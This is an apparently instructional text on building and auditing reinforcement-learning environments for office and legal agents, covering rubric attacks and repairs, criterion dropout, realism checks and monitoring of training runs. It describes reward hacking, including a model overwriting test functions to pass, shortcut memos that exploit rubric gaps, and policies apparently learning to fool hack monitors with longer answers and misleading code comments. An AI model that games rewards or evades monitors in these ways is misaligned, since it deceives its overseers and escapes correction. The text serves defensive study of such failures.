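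A builder can look for rubric gaps before any policy can exploit them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this search with an attacker model. The model reads the task and the rubric, writes a complete answer that should pass every criterion while failing the task, and describes the defect. In one example, the rubric requires only that the answer name the capital of France, so an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks.

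The grader marks the answer, and the attack continues only if the answer passes every rubric item. A quality judge that has not seen the rubric then decides whether the defect is real and does substantial harm. This check keeps the rubric from growing to cover trivial or imaginary faults.

A repair model makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch this defect and similar ones. The grader then marks the same answer again, and the answer must now fail at least one criterion. A reviewer checks that the repair caused the failure and that the new rubric still accepts other correct answers. The loop stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted repair.

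The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which the better answer was known. RubricArmor's rubrics identified the better answer 77.09% of the time, compared with 70.11% for rubrics that the same model wrote in one go and 73.97% for the best rival method. On one group of tests, the average number of criteria per rubric rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so most of the gain came from better criteria.

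Accuracy depended on whether the attacker wrote out the bad answer in full. When the attacker only described possible defects, accuracy was 71.69%. On two of the nine sets, it was lower than with the unrepaired rubrics, probably because some repairs penalised valid answers. When the attacker wrote a passing answer with no deliberate defect, and no judge confirmed a defect, accuracy was 72.80%.

The team then trained three small models on 2,000 everyday requests. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that corrected for length or style. This is indirect evidence of less reward hacking, because the researchers didn't measure hacking during training. The tasks had no files or tools. By default, one model played every role except the grader, so the attacker and the quality judge could miss the same flaws.

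RubricArmor would also miss the memo that lists all 40 contracts, because it counts an answer as an attack only if the answer gets full marks, and that memo gets 15 of 18. For a weighted rubric, the builder should count any bad answer that scores at least as high as an honest one.

The rival method, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) present in *Chasing the Tail*, prompts a model to turn the differences between two strong answers into new criteria. They argue that mistakes in scoring the best answers do the most harm. In their analysis, training multiplies the probability of an answer with reward $r$ by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the policy near its starting point. If $\beta$ is 0.2, the factor for an answer with a reward of 1 is about 148 times the factor for one with a reward of 0. A rubric that misranks the top answers therefore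 steers training badly even if it ranks all the poor ones correctly.

Revising the rubrics by comparing several varied pairs of strong answers raised the trained model's win rate against a stronger model from 21.7% to 34.4% in health and from 37.2% to 49.6% in finance. In longer runs, quality eventually declined, but later than with the initial rubrics. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged which answers won, which favours the method. On HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria, the score rose from 0.300 to 0.351.

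Builders shouldn't assume that generated rubrics are sound without such repairs. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests them on tasks that can't be completed from the evidence supplied, so an honest answer has to say so. On a selected set of 45 tasks, adversarial answers exploited at least 36% of each generator's rubrics. They exploited none of the rubrics that faithfully followed a list of permitted and prohibited claims. These rates depend heavily on the checker. Changing only its configuration moved one generator's rate between 33.3% and 75.6%. A builder could add an unanswerable question to the consent task by removing an amendment that determines whether one contract needs consent. The rubric should then reward a memo for asking for the amendment.

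### Dropping criteria at random

A fixed rubric gives the policy the same target at every step. If a tidy opening summary always satisfies "well organised", training will reinforce such summaries on every task that uses that criterion. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the target less predictable by ignoring a new random selection of each rubric's criteria at every training step, keeping at least three.

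All rollouts for the same prompt share one selection, because GRPO compares them with each other. Otherwise, Memo A might be graded only on the two contracts it missed and Memo D only on two that it found, and the worse memo would score higher. Sharing also gives every rollout in the group the same total weight, so the choice of denominator doesn't affect the advantages.

If the trainer drops each criterion with probability $f$, the advantage $u_i$ of rollout $i$, before division by the standard deviation, has the following mean and variance:

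$$\mathbb{E}[u_i] = (1-f)\,u_i^{\text{full}}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}[u_i] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{k,i}^2$$

Here $\delta_{k,i}$ is the rollout's mark on criterion $k$ minus the group's average mark. On average, dropout only shrinks the advantage. But if a rollout leads because of one heavily weighted criterion, its advantage becomes very noisy, while a rollout that is slightly better on many criteria keeps a steady lead. The researchers offer this as motivation but haven't established that it explains their results.

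The models were trained with a cheap grader, and a stronger grader from another company marked their answers on separate tests. Without dropout, the stronger grader's score for the largest medical model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap grader's score kept rising. The table gives the stronger grader's average late in training.

| Criteria dropped | None | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
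|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on difficult HealthBench questions (%) | 28.2 | 28.7 | 29.2 | 28.5 | 30.1 | 27.7 |

The researchers recommend dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria. The noise term $f(1-f)$ is largest when half are dropped, and if more are dropped, the rest may no longer cover the main aspects of a good answer. The medical results only weakly support such a precise range. Most settings had a single run, and two runs of a smaller medical model with the same 50% setting scored 26.2% and 23.1%, a larger difference than any in the table. The science result is more convincing, since dropping half the criteria raised the largest model's score from 50.4% to 57.4%.

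Dropout adds almost no computation, because the grader still marks the whole rubric in one call and the program ignores some of the marks. The reward on the full rubric during training barely changed, from 98.0% to 97.6% in medicine and from 94.8% to 95.7% in science.

Repeated criteria weaken dropout. If three criteria express the same requirement, dropping each with a probability of one half removes all three only one time in eight. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a whole. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six combinations of subject and model size. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the rollouts lowered the medical score to 27.0%, below that of the run with no intervention.

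Dropout can't supply a missing criterion or correct a bad weight. With half the consent criteria dropped at random, the full list still beats Memo A on average, because dropout halves both the average penalty and the average points at stake for the contracts Memo A missed. If the trainer always kept the 3-point penalty, Memo A would gain 3 points from it and lose an average of only 2 for the missed contracts, so it would score higher. Yang, Guo and colleagues mention protecting essential criteria in this way but didn't test it.

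### Adding criteria during training

Some faults appear only after a policy has trained for a while, so Rezaei and colleagues add criteria during training. For each prompt, they collect eight answers from the current policy and eight from a control, which is either the starting model or the policy from the previous step. A language model, instructed to separate helpful answers from those that game the system, compares the answers in pairs and writes criteria for differences that the rubric doesn't cover. The trainer removes duplicates and adds about eight criteria to the original rubric before updating the policy.

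With the previous policy as the control, the win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 46.4% under the fixed rubrics to 55.0%. The length-corrected win rate rose less, from 28.0% to 30.4%. Accuracy on the science test GPQA-Diamond rose from 36.2% to 38.1%. Writing criteria from one answer at a time worked less well than comparing two answers, with an AlpacaEval win rate of 48.1%. Adding the same general requirements to every rubric gave 44.4%, slightly worse than adding nothing.

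One of the resulting criteria was that the response "avoids over-specification and over-enumeration", which is close to what the consent rubric lacks. But the method can reveal a fault only if the two sets of answers differ in that respect. If every memo from both policies listed all 40 contracts, comparing them would not reveal the excessive listing.

Newer methods differ in how much of the rubric may change. *EvoRubric* (2026) keeps the base rubric and the grader fixed while a generator adds criteria. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the policy's errors to revise and reweight criteria but preserves the original requirements. *EvoRubrics* (2026), a separate method, trains the policy and the rubric generator against each other within each step, with both built on the same base model. Fixed requirements are safer for professional work because a generator and a policy that learn together could drift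 from what the client needs.

### Choosing a remedy

It makes sense to check the weights first, because this takes only arithmetic and none of the other remedies corrects them reliably. Attacking the rubric is the right choice when bad work may earn a high score, and it needs to be done only once, before training. With thousands of generated tasks, a builder could attack the rubrics for a sample from each task family and apply the repairs to the rest. Comparing strong answers helps when many rollouts already get full marks and their scores don't distinguish them.

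Dropout suits long generated rubrics with many generic criteria, like the medical ones, which averaged about 30 criteria each. The consent rubric has only ten criteria and one penalty, so dropping half would often leave no penalty. Revising the rubric during training helps with faults that no attacker predicted, but it needs many extra model calls. It also changes what the reward measures from one step to the next, so the builder has to track progress on a fixed rubric as well.

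### Reviewing one rubric

A builder can adapt RubricArmor's loop to review a single rubric by hand, starting with a list of ways to get full marks for a bad result. For the consent memo, now scored with J, an agent could name the right six contracts but give no reasons. It could bury the six names in a 60-page summary of the whole folder. Or it could name them correctly but tell the buyer to close the sale first and ask for consent afterwards.

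The next step is to write one of these memos in full, because a description doesn't show whether the grader would accept it. The memo with the bad closing advice earns all 18 points, while Memo A earns 13. A lawyer who hasn't seen the rubric should then confirm that the advice would harm the client.

The builder could add a penalty for telling the buyer to close before the consents arrive. By the same arithmetic as before, the penalty must be more than 5 points to put Memo A ahead. The builder could instead set the whole score to zero, as for damaged records, but then a single grader error would leave an honest memo with no reward.

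The grader should then mark the bad memo again, along with Memo A and several good memos that take different approaches. One of the good memos might advise closing without a minor consent if the seller agrees to cover any loss, a position a lawyer could defend. If the new penalty also applies to that memo, the builder should narrow the penalty to advice that leaves the buyer unprotected. The review can end when three new attacks in a row fail, and the builder should keep every bad memo to test later versions of the rubric.

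## Testing realism before scaling up

An environment with neutral file names, a reliable grader and a repaired rubric may still teach an agent little that is useful in a real law firm. Builders respond to this concern by calling their environments realistic, but they use the word for at least four properties, and an environment can have some of them without the others. It helps to check which of these properties an environment has before generating thousands of tasks, because a flaw in the pipeline will recur across them.

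### Four meanings of realism

In the simplest sense, an environment is realistic if its files look real. A lawyer who opens one of the 40 contracts finds ordinary numbering, plausible parties and an occasional clumsy sentence. The task can also be realistic in the sense that professionals do it, as they do when they check contracts for consents before a sale.

A simulated task should also be hard for the same reasons as the real one. In a real data room, an amendment may have changed the relevant clause, or the clause's meaning may depend on a definition in another agreement. In a simulated one, the agent may fail because the document reader cuts off long files. Both kinds of difficulty lower the score, but only the first is worth paying to train on.

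The last meaning of realism is transfer, where an agent trained in simulated data rooms does better work in real ones. Only transfer shows that the agent has learned the job, because an agent can earn reward in a lifelike workplace in ways that work nowhere else. If the builder used 40 contracts from a real sale, and the seller's lawyers happened to have named the six important ones after the counterparties, the file-name shortcut would still work. Real material can even make cheating easier. OpenSWE used real bugs, and the agent could download their published fixes.

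### Difficulty from the wrong causes

A low success rate is weak evidence that tasks are as demanding as real work, though builders sometimes offer it as proof. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) show why in *LegoEnv*. They generated business tasks on simulated applications and admitted a task only if its checking program rejected the untouched records and accepted a reference solution. A capable model then attempted each of 4,662 admitted tasks eight times and never solved 1,324 (28%) of them.

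Those 1,324 tasks looked no different from the rest, but an agent that diagnosed the failures attributed 52% of them to the checking program, usually because it required something that neither the request nor the business rules had mentioned. In another 23%, a record or tool that the agent needed was missing or inconsistent. Only 25%, or about 330 tasks, were sound but too hard for the model. Repairs raised the share of solvable tasks from 71.6% to 88.3%, and the 997 repairs addressed 33 underlying causes.

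A task can also be too easy because the request includes information the agent would otherwise have to find. Turing's *Evaluating Tool-Using Agents in Production-Oriented Environments with OpenEnv* (2026) measures this in Calendar Gym, a simulated calendar service with more than 25 tools modelled on Google Calendar. One request was to give Alice access to Bob's project calendar. Agents succeeded 89% of the time when the request contained the calendar's identifier, and 41% when it described the calendar in ordinary words. Some agents took the first calendar that seemed to match, and others invented an identifier.

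The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) rounds these figures to 90% and 40% and applies them to tasks in general, but Turing reports them only for this scenario. Turing doesn't name the models or give the number of attempts, so the exact gap is uncertain. The direction of the gap is easy to believe, because Bob has several calendars and the agent has to work out which one the request refers to. A task generator has access to every identifier and can easily put one in the request. A policy trained only on such requests gets no practice at finding the right record, which an office assistant routinely has to do.

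Calendar Gym also shows that closely copying real software doesn't prevent reward hacking. Turing's sample reward function gives 1 point for each successful action. If a trainer added up those points, an agent could probably raise its reward by repeatedly listing the same calendars. Calendar Gym's separate database checks, which resemble ThinkingBox's, would not reward this repetition.

### Linked applications and simulated tools

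In office work, the information needed for one step often sits in a different application. A survey by Xu and colleagues cites a matched comparison of training with and without such links between applications. Training in single-service environments led to 12.83% success on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows that cross several applications. Training in environments that combine several services led to 33.33% success.

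Those figures come from *CompoWorld* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Its generator draws a path through five simulated services, where each step needs a fact that only the previous service can supply. The path visits at least one service twice, because something in between has made the earlier information outdated. In one task, the agent starts from a calendar entry for a meetup, finds the instructions in a shared mailbox and checks the weather forecast. If the forecast includes snow, it must move the event online and invite the confirmed volunteers. Five irrelevant services are available as distractions.

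Each model in the comparison began as the same starting model and learned from 1,000 recorded attempts in the same number of environments. The starting model scored 10.33% on AutomationBench, so training on single services added only 2.5 points. On a test of banking customer support, training on single services lowered the score from 10.65 to 9.62, while training on combined services raised it to 17.53.

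The combined tasks are also more complex and varied, and they closely resemble AutomationBench in form, so the links between services may not explain the whole gain. The comparison also used imitation, so it doesn't show what a policy would do if it could exploit a reward. When the researchers later added reinforcement learning on 1,000 tasks, the average across eight benchmarks rose by only 1.2 points, and the AutomationBench score barely changed, from 32.67% to 32.33%.

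Combining services makes the structure of the work more realistic. Li and colleagues tested how much the software itself matters, using OfficeBench, a set of tasks in applications such as Word, Excel, email and calendars. They trained a small model by reinforcement learning on tasks that use one application, then tested it on tasks that use two or three. One run used real programs as the tools, while in the other OpenAI's o4-mini model generated the tools' responses and assigned the reward.

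| Training | Two applications (%) | Three applications (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 57.8 | 27.3 |
| Then reinforcement learning with real tools | 60.8 | 28.6 |
| Then reinforcement learning with simulated tools | 64.7 | 34.5 |

Training with simulated tools gave better results than training with the real software. Li and colleagues suggest this was because the real software returned short, fixed error messages, while the simulator's messages explained what had gone wrong, for example that a meeting overlapped with a lunch break. The published percentages are consistent with test sets of 51 and 55 tasks, which would make the simulator's lead about two tasks in one set and three in the other. The result shows that training can transfer without authentic tools, but the lead is too small to show that simulated tools are better.

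### The case for expert-built environments

Surge AI, which sells environments written by people, makes the most detailed argument for them. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated online shop for computer parts, where the agent works in customer support. The shop has more than 2,500 records of 14 types, including orders, warranties and compatibility rules, and the agent has 23 tools. Experts wrote the tasks and rubrics.

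Some of the difficulty comes from problems that a real support team would also face. Records are incomplete, timestamps conflict, and the search tool returns at most ten results without warning that there are more. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to find all November orders for a product, it received ten, going back only to 18 November, and treated the list as complete.

Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, a large open-weight model, with one pass of reinforcement learning over 1,000 tasks. On 150 other tasks from the same shop, the model met every criterion 36.76% of the time, up from 25.37% before training. These tasks use the same records and tools as the training tasks, so some of the gain could come from knowledge of the shop itself. Scores on outside tests are better evidence, and they also rose, from 68.7% to 76.1% on τ²-Bench Retail, a retail customer-service test, and from 91.0% to 95.5%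 on a test of calling several functions at once.

On Toolathlon, which has 108 long tasks in 32 applications, the model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 18.8% to 25.6%, and the number of tasks it solved in all three attempts rose from 10 to 19. Many of these tasks, such as grading assignments or managing servers, have little to do with selling computer parts, so familiarity with the shop is unlikely to explain the improvement.

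Mehta and colleagues attribute the transfer to varied tasks, expert rubrics and realistic workflows. They argue that synthetic data may contain "distributional artifacts that limit transfer", meaning regularities that help an agent only in training. The file-name shortcut would be an example. But they did not train a model on a synthetic version of the shop for comparison, and leave that to future work. They also report no error rate for the language model that graded the training attempts, relying instead on specific, factual criteria.

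### The case for generated environments

Training on large synthetic sets can also improve scores on outside benchmarks. Zou and colleagues trained models of three sizes and tested each on six such benchmarks. Scores rose in 17 of the 18 comparisons, with average gains of 8.7, 6.4 and 4.1 points. They also tested a model under a harness that wasn't used to collect its training data. Its pass rate rose from 15.5% to 24.5%, so it hadn't merely learned to work with a particular harness.

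These gains don't settle the argument either. The models imitated 17,312 selected recordings before training by reinforcement learning, and the published averages combine the two stages. The main tests also ran mostly under OpenClaw, one of the two harnesses that had supplied the recordings. The table gives examples from both sides and from the run in which Jiang and colleagues used their checking programs as the reward. Readers can't use it to rank the environments, because the models, tests and training methods all differ.

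| Environments | Written by | Training | Outside test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corecraft | Experts | Reinforcement learning | Toolathlon | 18.8 | 25.6 |
| Corecraft | Experts | Reinforcement learning | τ²-Bench Retail | 68.7 | 76.1 |
| Cowork-Gym, 27-billion-parameter model | Language models | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | ClawMark | 62.3 | 72.5 |
| Cowork-Gym, 27-billion-parameter model | Language models | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | WildClawBench | 37.3 | 42.4 |
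| LegoEnv | Language models, using real datasets and software | Reinforcement learning | AutomationBench | 37.6 | 40.3 |

Jiang and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of realism directly. Their tasks normally use tables from public datasets and goals taken from published business procedures. They made one version of the training set with generated tables and another with generated goals. They then trained the same model by imitation on 885 recordings from each version. AutomationBench scores were 30.3% with real material, 28.0% with generated tables and 27.3% with generated goals.

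The model scored 16.0% before training, so the generated versions still produced about four fifths of the gain. Artefacts may not explain the remaining difference, because both generated versions also covered fewer distinct environments and the generated goals had a different mix of work. Among 3,471 goals, the number that involved deleting or archiving a row rose from 11 to 332, while the number that involved replying to or updating helpdesk tickets fell from 302 to 34. A builder can correct this kind of imbalance by controlling how many tasks of each kind the pipeline writes. Each version had only one training run, and a language model wrote the requests and checks in all three.

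Nobody has published the experiment that would decide between the two views. Researchers would take one expert-built environment, generate a synthetic counterpart with the same tools and number of tasks, and train the same model on each by reinforcement learning, with the same grader and several random seeds. People would then mark both models' work on real tasks that neither environment's builders had seen. If artefacts limit transfer, the model trained on synthetic tasks should do well in its own environment but worse on the real tasks, and adding more tasks from the same generator shouldn't help much. If the problem is coverage, generating more varied tasks should close the gap.

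A second comparison should hold the budget constant instead of the number of tasks. At the prices Barber and Denain found, 1,000 expert tasks cost between $200,000 and $2 million, so a generated set could be somewhat worse per task and still be the better purchase.

### When benchmarks miss differences in real work

An outside benchmark is still a simulation with its own tasks and scoring, so a model can improve on it without improving as much at real work. Suppose two models tie on an index of benchmark results, and a law firm has both write memos on its past deals. Partners grading the memos could still find one model much better, for instance because it identifies the consents that could block a sale while the other gives every clause equal weight.

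A builder using the index to choose between them would have had no reason to prefer either. The gap might also differ in a bank, so the builder should run this kind of test on the work the agent is meant to do.

Two public tests come closer to professional work than most benchmarks. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) uses tasks based on the work of people in 44 occupations, and experts compare the model's document with a professional's without knowing which is which. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), from the data supplier Mercor, agents work in simulated workplaces on 480 tasks written by investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers. Both are useful outside tests for an office environment. But Mercor has published all its tasks and OpenAI has published 220, so a builder can copy their format, deliberately or not, and a pipeline can collect the tasks from the web.

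### An audit in five steps

The cheapest check is a blind comparison of files. The builder gives practising lawyers 100 pairs of contracts, each with one real and one generated, and asks which is generated. The real contracts can come from companies' public filings, and the builder should replace the names in both documents the same way. Someone who guesses will get about 50 right, and has less than a 3% chance of getting 60 or more.

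The lawyers should give a reason for each choice, because the reasons are more useful than the score. Identical tidy headings are a cosmetic fault if every generated contract has them, but if only the six contracts that need consent do, an agent could use the headings as a shortcut, which the partial-input tests should confirm. The lawyers should also look at the whole folder, since a real data room has duplicates, unsigned drafts and poor scans.

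Next, a lawyer should attempt a sample of the tasks with the same request, files and tools as the agent, without seeing the rubric. The lawyer notes whatever slows the work down and whether it would happen in practice. An ambiguous amendment would come up in practice, but a search tool that can't find a phrase in an open document probably wouldn't. The training grader then marks the lawyer's memo. A low score for competent work suggests a hidden requirement of the kind Jiang and colleagues found. The sample should include some tasks that no model has solved, because such faults are more common among them.

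The builder can then remove hints from the requests, as Turing did with the calendar identifier. The consent task could have three versions:

- "Check the assignment and change-of-control clauses in these six contracts."
- "Which contracts in the data room need consent before the sale?"
- "Is there anything in the data room that could hold up closing?"

A large drop in success between two versions shows how much the agent depended on the wording. Lawyers can say which version sounds like a request from a partner, and most of the training set should be written that way. If success barely falls when the six contracts are no longer listed, the agent may be reading well, or the files may make the answer too obvious. Twenty attempts per version are enough to detect a gap as large as Turing's, but reliably detecting a 10-point gap takes nearly 400.

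The next step is a small training run, with outside tests before and after it. It should use reinforcement learning, because a policy that only imitates recordings has no reward to exploit. Even a few hundred tasks may be informative. In *CompoWorld*'s imitation experiments, 100 recordings improved all four outside benchmarks, but tripling the data from 1,000 recordings to 3,000 lowered AutomationBench from 33.33% to 32.67% and SkillsBench, another agent test, from 45.13 to 40.91.

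The outside tests should also cover behaviour that the environment never rewards. Every request in LegoEnv asks for at least one change to a record. After imitation training, two models became worse at recognising when they should not call a function, and their scores fell by 5.2 and 8.2 points. Similarly, if every consent task includes a contract that needs consent, a model could learn to always find a problem, which would be a nuisance to a buyer. Some of the data rooms should therefore contain no contract that needs consent.

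The last step is a test on real work that the builders have never seen. Someone outside the team collects files from completed sales, with the clients' permission, and the models run on a system that the firm controls. Lawyers then compare memos from the trained and untrained models without knowing which is which. In 100 comparisons, the trained model needs about 60 wins before luck is an unlikely explanation. The builders should receive only the totals, because if they repair the environment in response to individual memos, the files are no longer held out and the next test needs new ones. If a model has improved in the environment but not on these files, the builders should stop generating tasks and find the cause.

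### What a clean sample proves

Experts can inspect only a small part of a generated set, so the builder needs to know what a clean sample rules out. Suppose reviewers examine 300 environments chosen at random and find no defects. If a share $p$ of all environments is defective, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest defect rate still compatible with it at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

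$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

A defect rate of about 1% therefore remains possible. At that rate, about 649 of the roughly 64,900 environments built by Zou and colleagues would be defective, including about 29 of the 2,873 they used for reinforcement learning. Even 29 could be a problem, because training would strongly reinforce using a leaked answer on a task where honest attempts mostly fail.

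If the reviewers find one defect, the limit rises to about 1.6%, or more than 1,000 environments. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean reviews. The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every defect. If they catch only 80%, the limit from 300 clean reviews is 1.24%, or about 800 defective environments.

Random sampling is also poor at finding a fault confined to one kind of task. If a faulty template produced 0.5% of the set, or about 325 environments, a random sample of 300 would miss all of them 22% of the time. Jiang and colleagues' 997 repairs traced back to 33 causes, which suggests that defects in generated environments tend to share causes. The builder should therefore review a few environments from every template and simulated application as well as the random sample. If one is defective, the builder should search the whole set for the same cause before repairing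 anything by hand.

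## Watching the training run and deciding when to stop

Checks before training show how well an environment resists reward hacking by the initial policy. Each update changes the policy, and a shortcut it almost never takes at the start can become its usual method within a hundred steps.

Researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on programming problems with one deliberate loophole. The request named the function that would test the solution, and the model could replace the real tests by writing its own version of that function. Before training, it did this or tried to in 0.09% of attempts. In every run without a countermeasure, it found the loophole after about 80 to 100 training steps. After 200 steps, about 79% of its attempts passed only because of the loophole.

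A check of 100 rollouts before training would have had a 91% chance of missing the loophole. But each training step used 256 rollouts, so the first 80 steps would have included about 18 attempts to exploit it even if the policy hadn't changed.

### What to record during the run

The most useful comparison is between the training reward and the reference panel's score on a fixed set of held-out tasks. In all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training reward peaked at or next to the final checkpoint, even in the weak-grader runs, where the panel's score peaked much earlier.

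The comparison adds less than 2% to the number of markings, though panel models cost more per answer than the training grader. Every 25 steps, three panel models each marked 300 answers, for a total of 900 markings. The training grader marked more than 50,000 answers in the same period, according to the run's published settings.

Response length is even easier to track. Medical answers grew to 4.1 times their original length with the weak grader and 2.8 times with the strong one, while science answers grew to 2.4 and 1.6 times. Because answers also grew in the better runs, longer memos are worth checking for reward hacking, but their length doesn't prove it.

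The builder should also count the groups in which every rollout gets full marks. Trainers usually discard these groups, so the count has to happen before that step. A rising count may mean that the policy has mastered the tasks, or that all its rollouts use the same shortcut.

None of these figures would expose the file-name shortcut in the consent task, because the resulting memo is correct. A log of how many contracts the agent opened would show it. The table lists suggested follow-ups for several patterns.

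| Pattern | Possible cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward rises but the panel's score doesn't | Grader error | Read the newly credited criteria |
| Both scores rise, but lawyers prefer earlier memos | Rubric gap | Attack the rubric again |
| Both scores rise while the agent opens fewer contracts | Shortcut in the files | Repeat the partial-input tests on the current policy |
| More groups get full marks throughout | Easy tasks or a shared shortcut | Compare the panel's marks and the actions taken |
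| Memos grow but the panel's score stays flat | Padding or claims of correctness | Read the added passages |

Someone also has to read whole rollouts, including the tool calls. If 2% of rollouts contain a hack, a random sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance. The highest-scoring rollouts are worth reading separately, since training reinforces them most. A language model can screen many more, but people should still read some of those it doesn't flag.

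### The self-internalisation gap

Sometimes a builder can't use an outside panel, for example because a client won't let its contracts go to three other companies. For these cases, Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that uses only the policy and the rubric. It takes text the policy wrote with the rubric in view and compares how likely the policy is to write that text with and without the rubric.

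At each checkpoint, the researchers put the rubric in the policy's instructions and drew 10 answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculated the average log-probability per token of each answer twice, once with the rubric in view and once with only the question. The self-internalisation gap is the average difference:

$$\Delta^{(t)} = \frac{1}{|D|K}\sum_{i,j}\left[\ell^{\text{prompt}}(o_{i,j}^{(t)})-\ell^{\text{cond}}(o_{i,j}^{(t)})\right]$$

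Here $|D|$ is the number of questions, $K$ is the number of answers to each, and $o_{i,j}^{(t)}$ is answer $j$ to question $i$ at checkpoint $t$. The two $\ell$ terms are the log-probabilities without and with the rubric. The gap is normally negative, because the answers came from the policy that could see the rubric.

Suppose an answer's log-probability averages −0.6 per token with the rubric and −0.9 without it. The gap is −0.3, so removing the rubric makes each token about 26% less likely on average. If training moves the gap to −0.1, the reduction is only about 10%, which means that the policy without the rubric has come closer to writing what it would write with it.

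The measure is useful only if the answers written with the rubric are good. Mahmoud and colleagues used their panel to check this in the two weak-grader runs. Those answers averaged 0.81 in medicine and 0.67 in science, with little change during training. Without the rubric, the policy scored at least 0.45 lower in medicine and 0.32 lower in science at every checkpoint. A builder who applies the method to a new kind of work should repeat this check. It requires a panel or human experts once or twice, but not throughout the run.

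Within each of the four runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. The two also peaked within 100 steps of each other in every run, which is more persuasive because two measures that both improve early in training will correlate to some extent anyway.

In the medical run with the weak grader, the gap and the panel's score both peaked at step 250, close to the HealthBench peak at step 200. Mahmoud and colleagues report that the HealthBench score then lost a quarter of its earlier gain, although their published scores imply about a fifth. With the 32-billion-parameter policy, the gap peaked 75 steps before the panel's score. For all three policy sizes, stopping at the gap's peak would have given a panel score within 0.13% of the best.

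The gap can't reveal a bad rubric, because the rubric defines the gap's target. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap kept closing until the end of the run, but judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model. If the consent rubric rewarded a list of all 40 contracts, a policy could close the gap by learning to write that list.

Nobody has reported testing the measure on long agent rollouts. The consent rubric names the six contracts, so a policy that sees it could copy the answer without reading anything else. Before using the measure, a builder would probably have to remove such facts from the rubric and exclude tool output from the calculation.

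For a first run, a reasonable rule is to save a checkpoint every 25 steps, stop when the panel's score has gone 100 steps without a new best, and keep the best checkpoint. In the medical run with the weak grader, this rule would have stopped training at about step 350 and kept the checkpoint from step 250. If the panel is unavailable, the gap can replace its score, as long as people still compare memos from different checkpoints.

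### Responding to a detected hack

A bad trend may call for stopping the run, but the trainer has more options when a single hack is detected. The best is to repair the flaw in the environment, so that the policy has to do the task to earn reward. Repair takes time, and other rollouts may already be using the flaw. In the meantime, the trainer can give the hacked rollout zero reward, as *MiMo-V2.6* describes, drop it from the update, or subtract a penalty from its reward.

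Suppose a group in the consent task contains the file-name memo, which scored 16 points, and Memos A, C and D, which scored 14, 9 and 9. A monitor (a program or model that looks for hacks) has flagged the file-name memo. The table gives the advantages under each of these responses.

| Response | File-name memo | Memo A | Memos C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.30 | 0.65 | −0.97 |
| Drop the rollout | No update | 1.41 | −0.71 |
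| Zero reward | −1.58 | 1.19 | 0.20 |
| Subtract 18 points | −1.62 | 1.11 | 0.26 |

Dropping the memo keeps the comparison among the other three fair but doesn't discourage the shortcut. Giving it zero reward does discourage the shortcut, but also gives the two weak memos a small positive advantage. The larger penalty adds little here because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. It matters more on hard tasks because, if every honest attempt also scores zero, a hack with zero reward is treated the same as an honest failure.

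The experiment with Qwen3-4B compared dropping with a penalty, using three training runs for each setting. Both methods worked when the monitor was perfect. Hacking stayed near zero with the penalty and reached 0.9% with dropping, and both policies solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. However, policies trained with dropping kept trying to replace the tests because no update had discouraged them from trying.

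When monitors made mistakes, as real ones do, hacking rose above 20% in four of the runs that dropped rollouts and in one that used a penalty. But the penalties also fell on honest solutions, and at the same monitor accuracy they reduced coding performance slightly more than dropping rollouts did.

One failure came from a penalty that was too small. A correct solution earned 3 points plus 0.5 for its format, and the penalty was 3. A detected hack therefore earned 0.5, the same as an honest wrong answer in the right format, while an undetected one earned 3.5. With a monitor that missed 10% of hacks, the average hack earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8, so hacking still paid better than failing honestly. If the monitor misses a share $m$ of hacks, the penalty $P$ has to satisfy

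$$3.5-(1-m)P<0.5,\quad\text{that is,}\quad P>\frac{3}{1-m}.$$

The minimum penalty is 3.33 points when the monitor misses 10% of hacks and 4.29 points when it misses 30%. These figures don't account for false alarms, which become more harmful as the penalty grows.

Dropping rollouts failed in another way. In one run, the monitor removed more than half of them, so the few hacks it missed made up a large part of each update.

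Some policies also appeared to learn how to get past the monitors. In the runs where hacking took hold, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the first and last ten steps. One policy wrote much longer answers, on which the language-model monitor was less accurate. Others added unnecessary comments and misleading explanations to their code, though the evidence for this is more tentative. There were too few such runs to prove that the policies had adapted to the monitors. It is sensible to keep a second monitor whose verdicts never affect the reward, for the same reason that the reference panel never gives rewards.

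The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions explicitly permit or request the hack. The trainer removes those instructions after training, hoping the model has learned to hack only when told to. Protection was modest and varied widely between runs, and the most protective prompt reduced coding performance the most. Even when the method works, the policy has practiced exploiting the loophole instead of doing the intended work, so a builder who wants an agent to read contracts still has to fix the task.

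### How much hacking to tolerate

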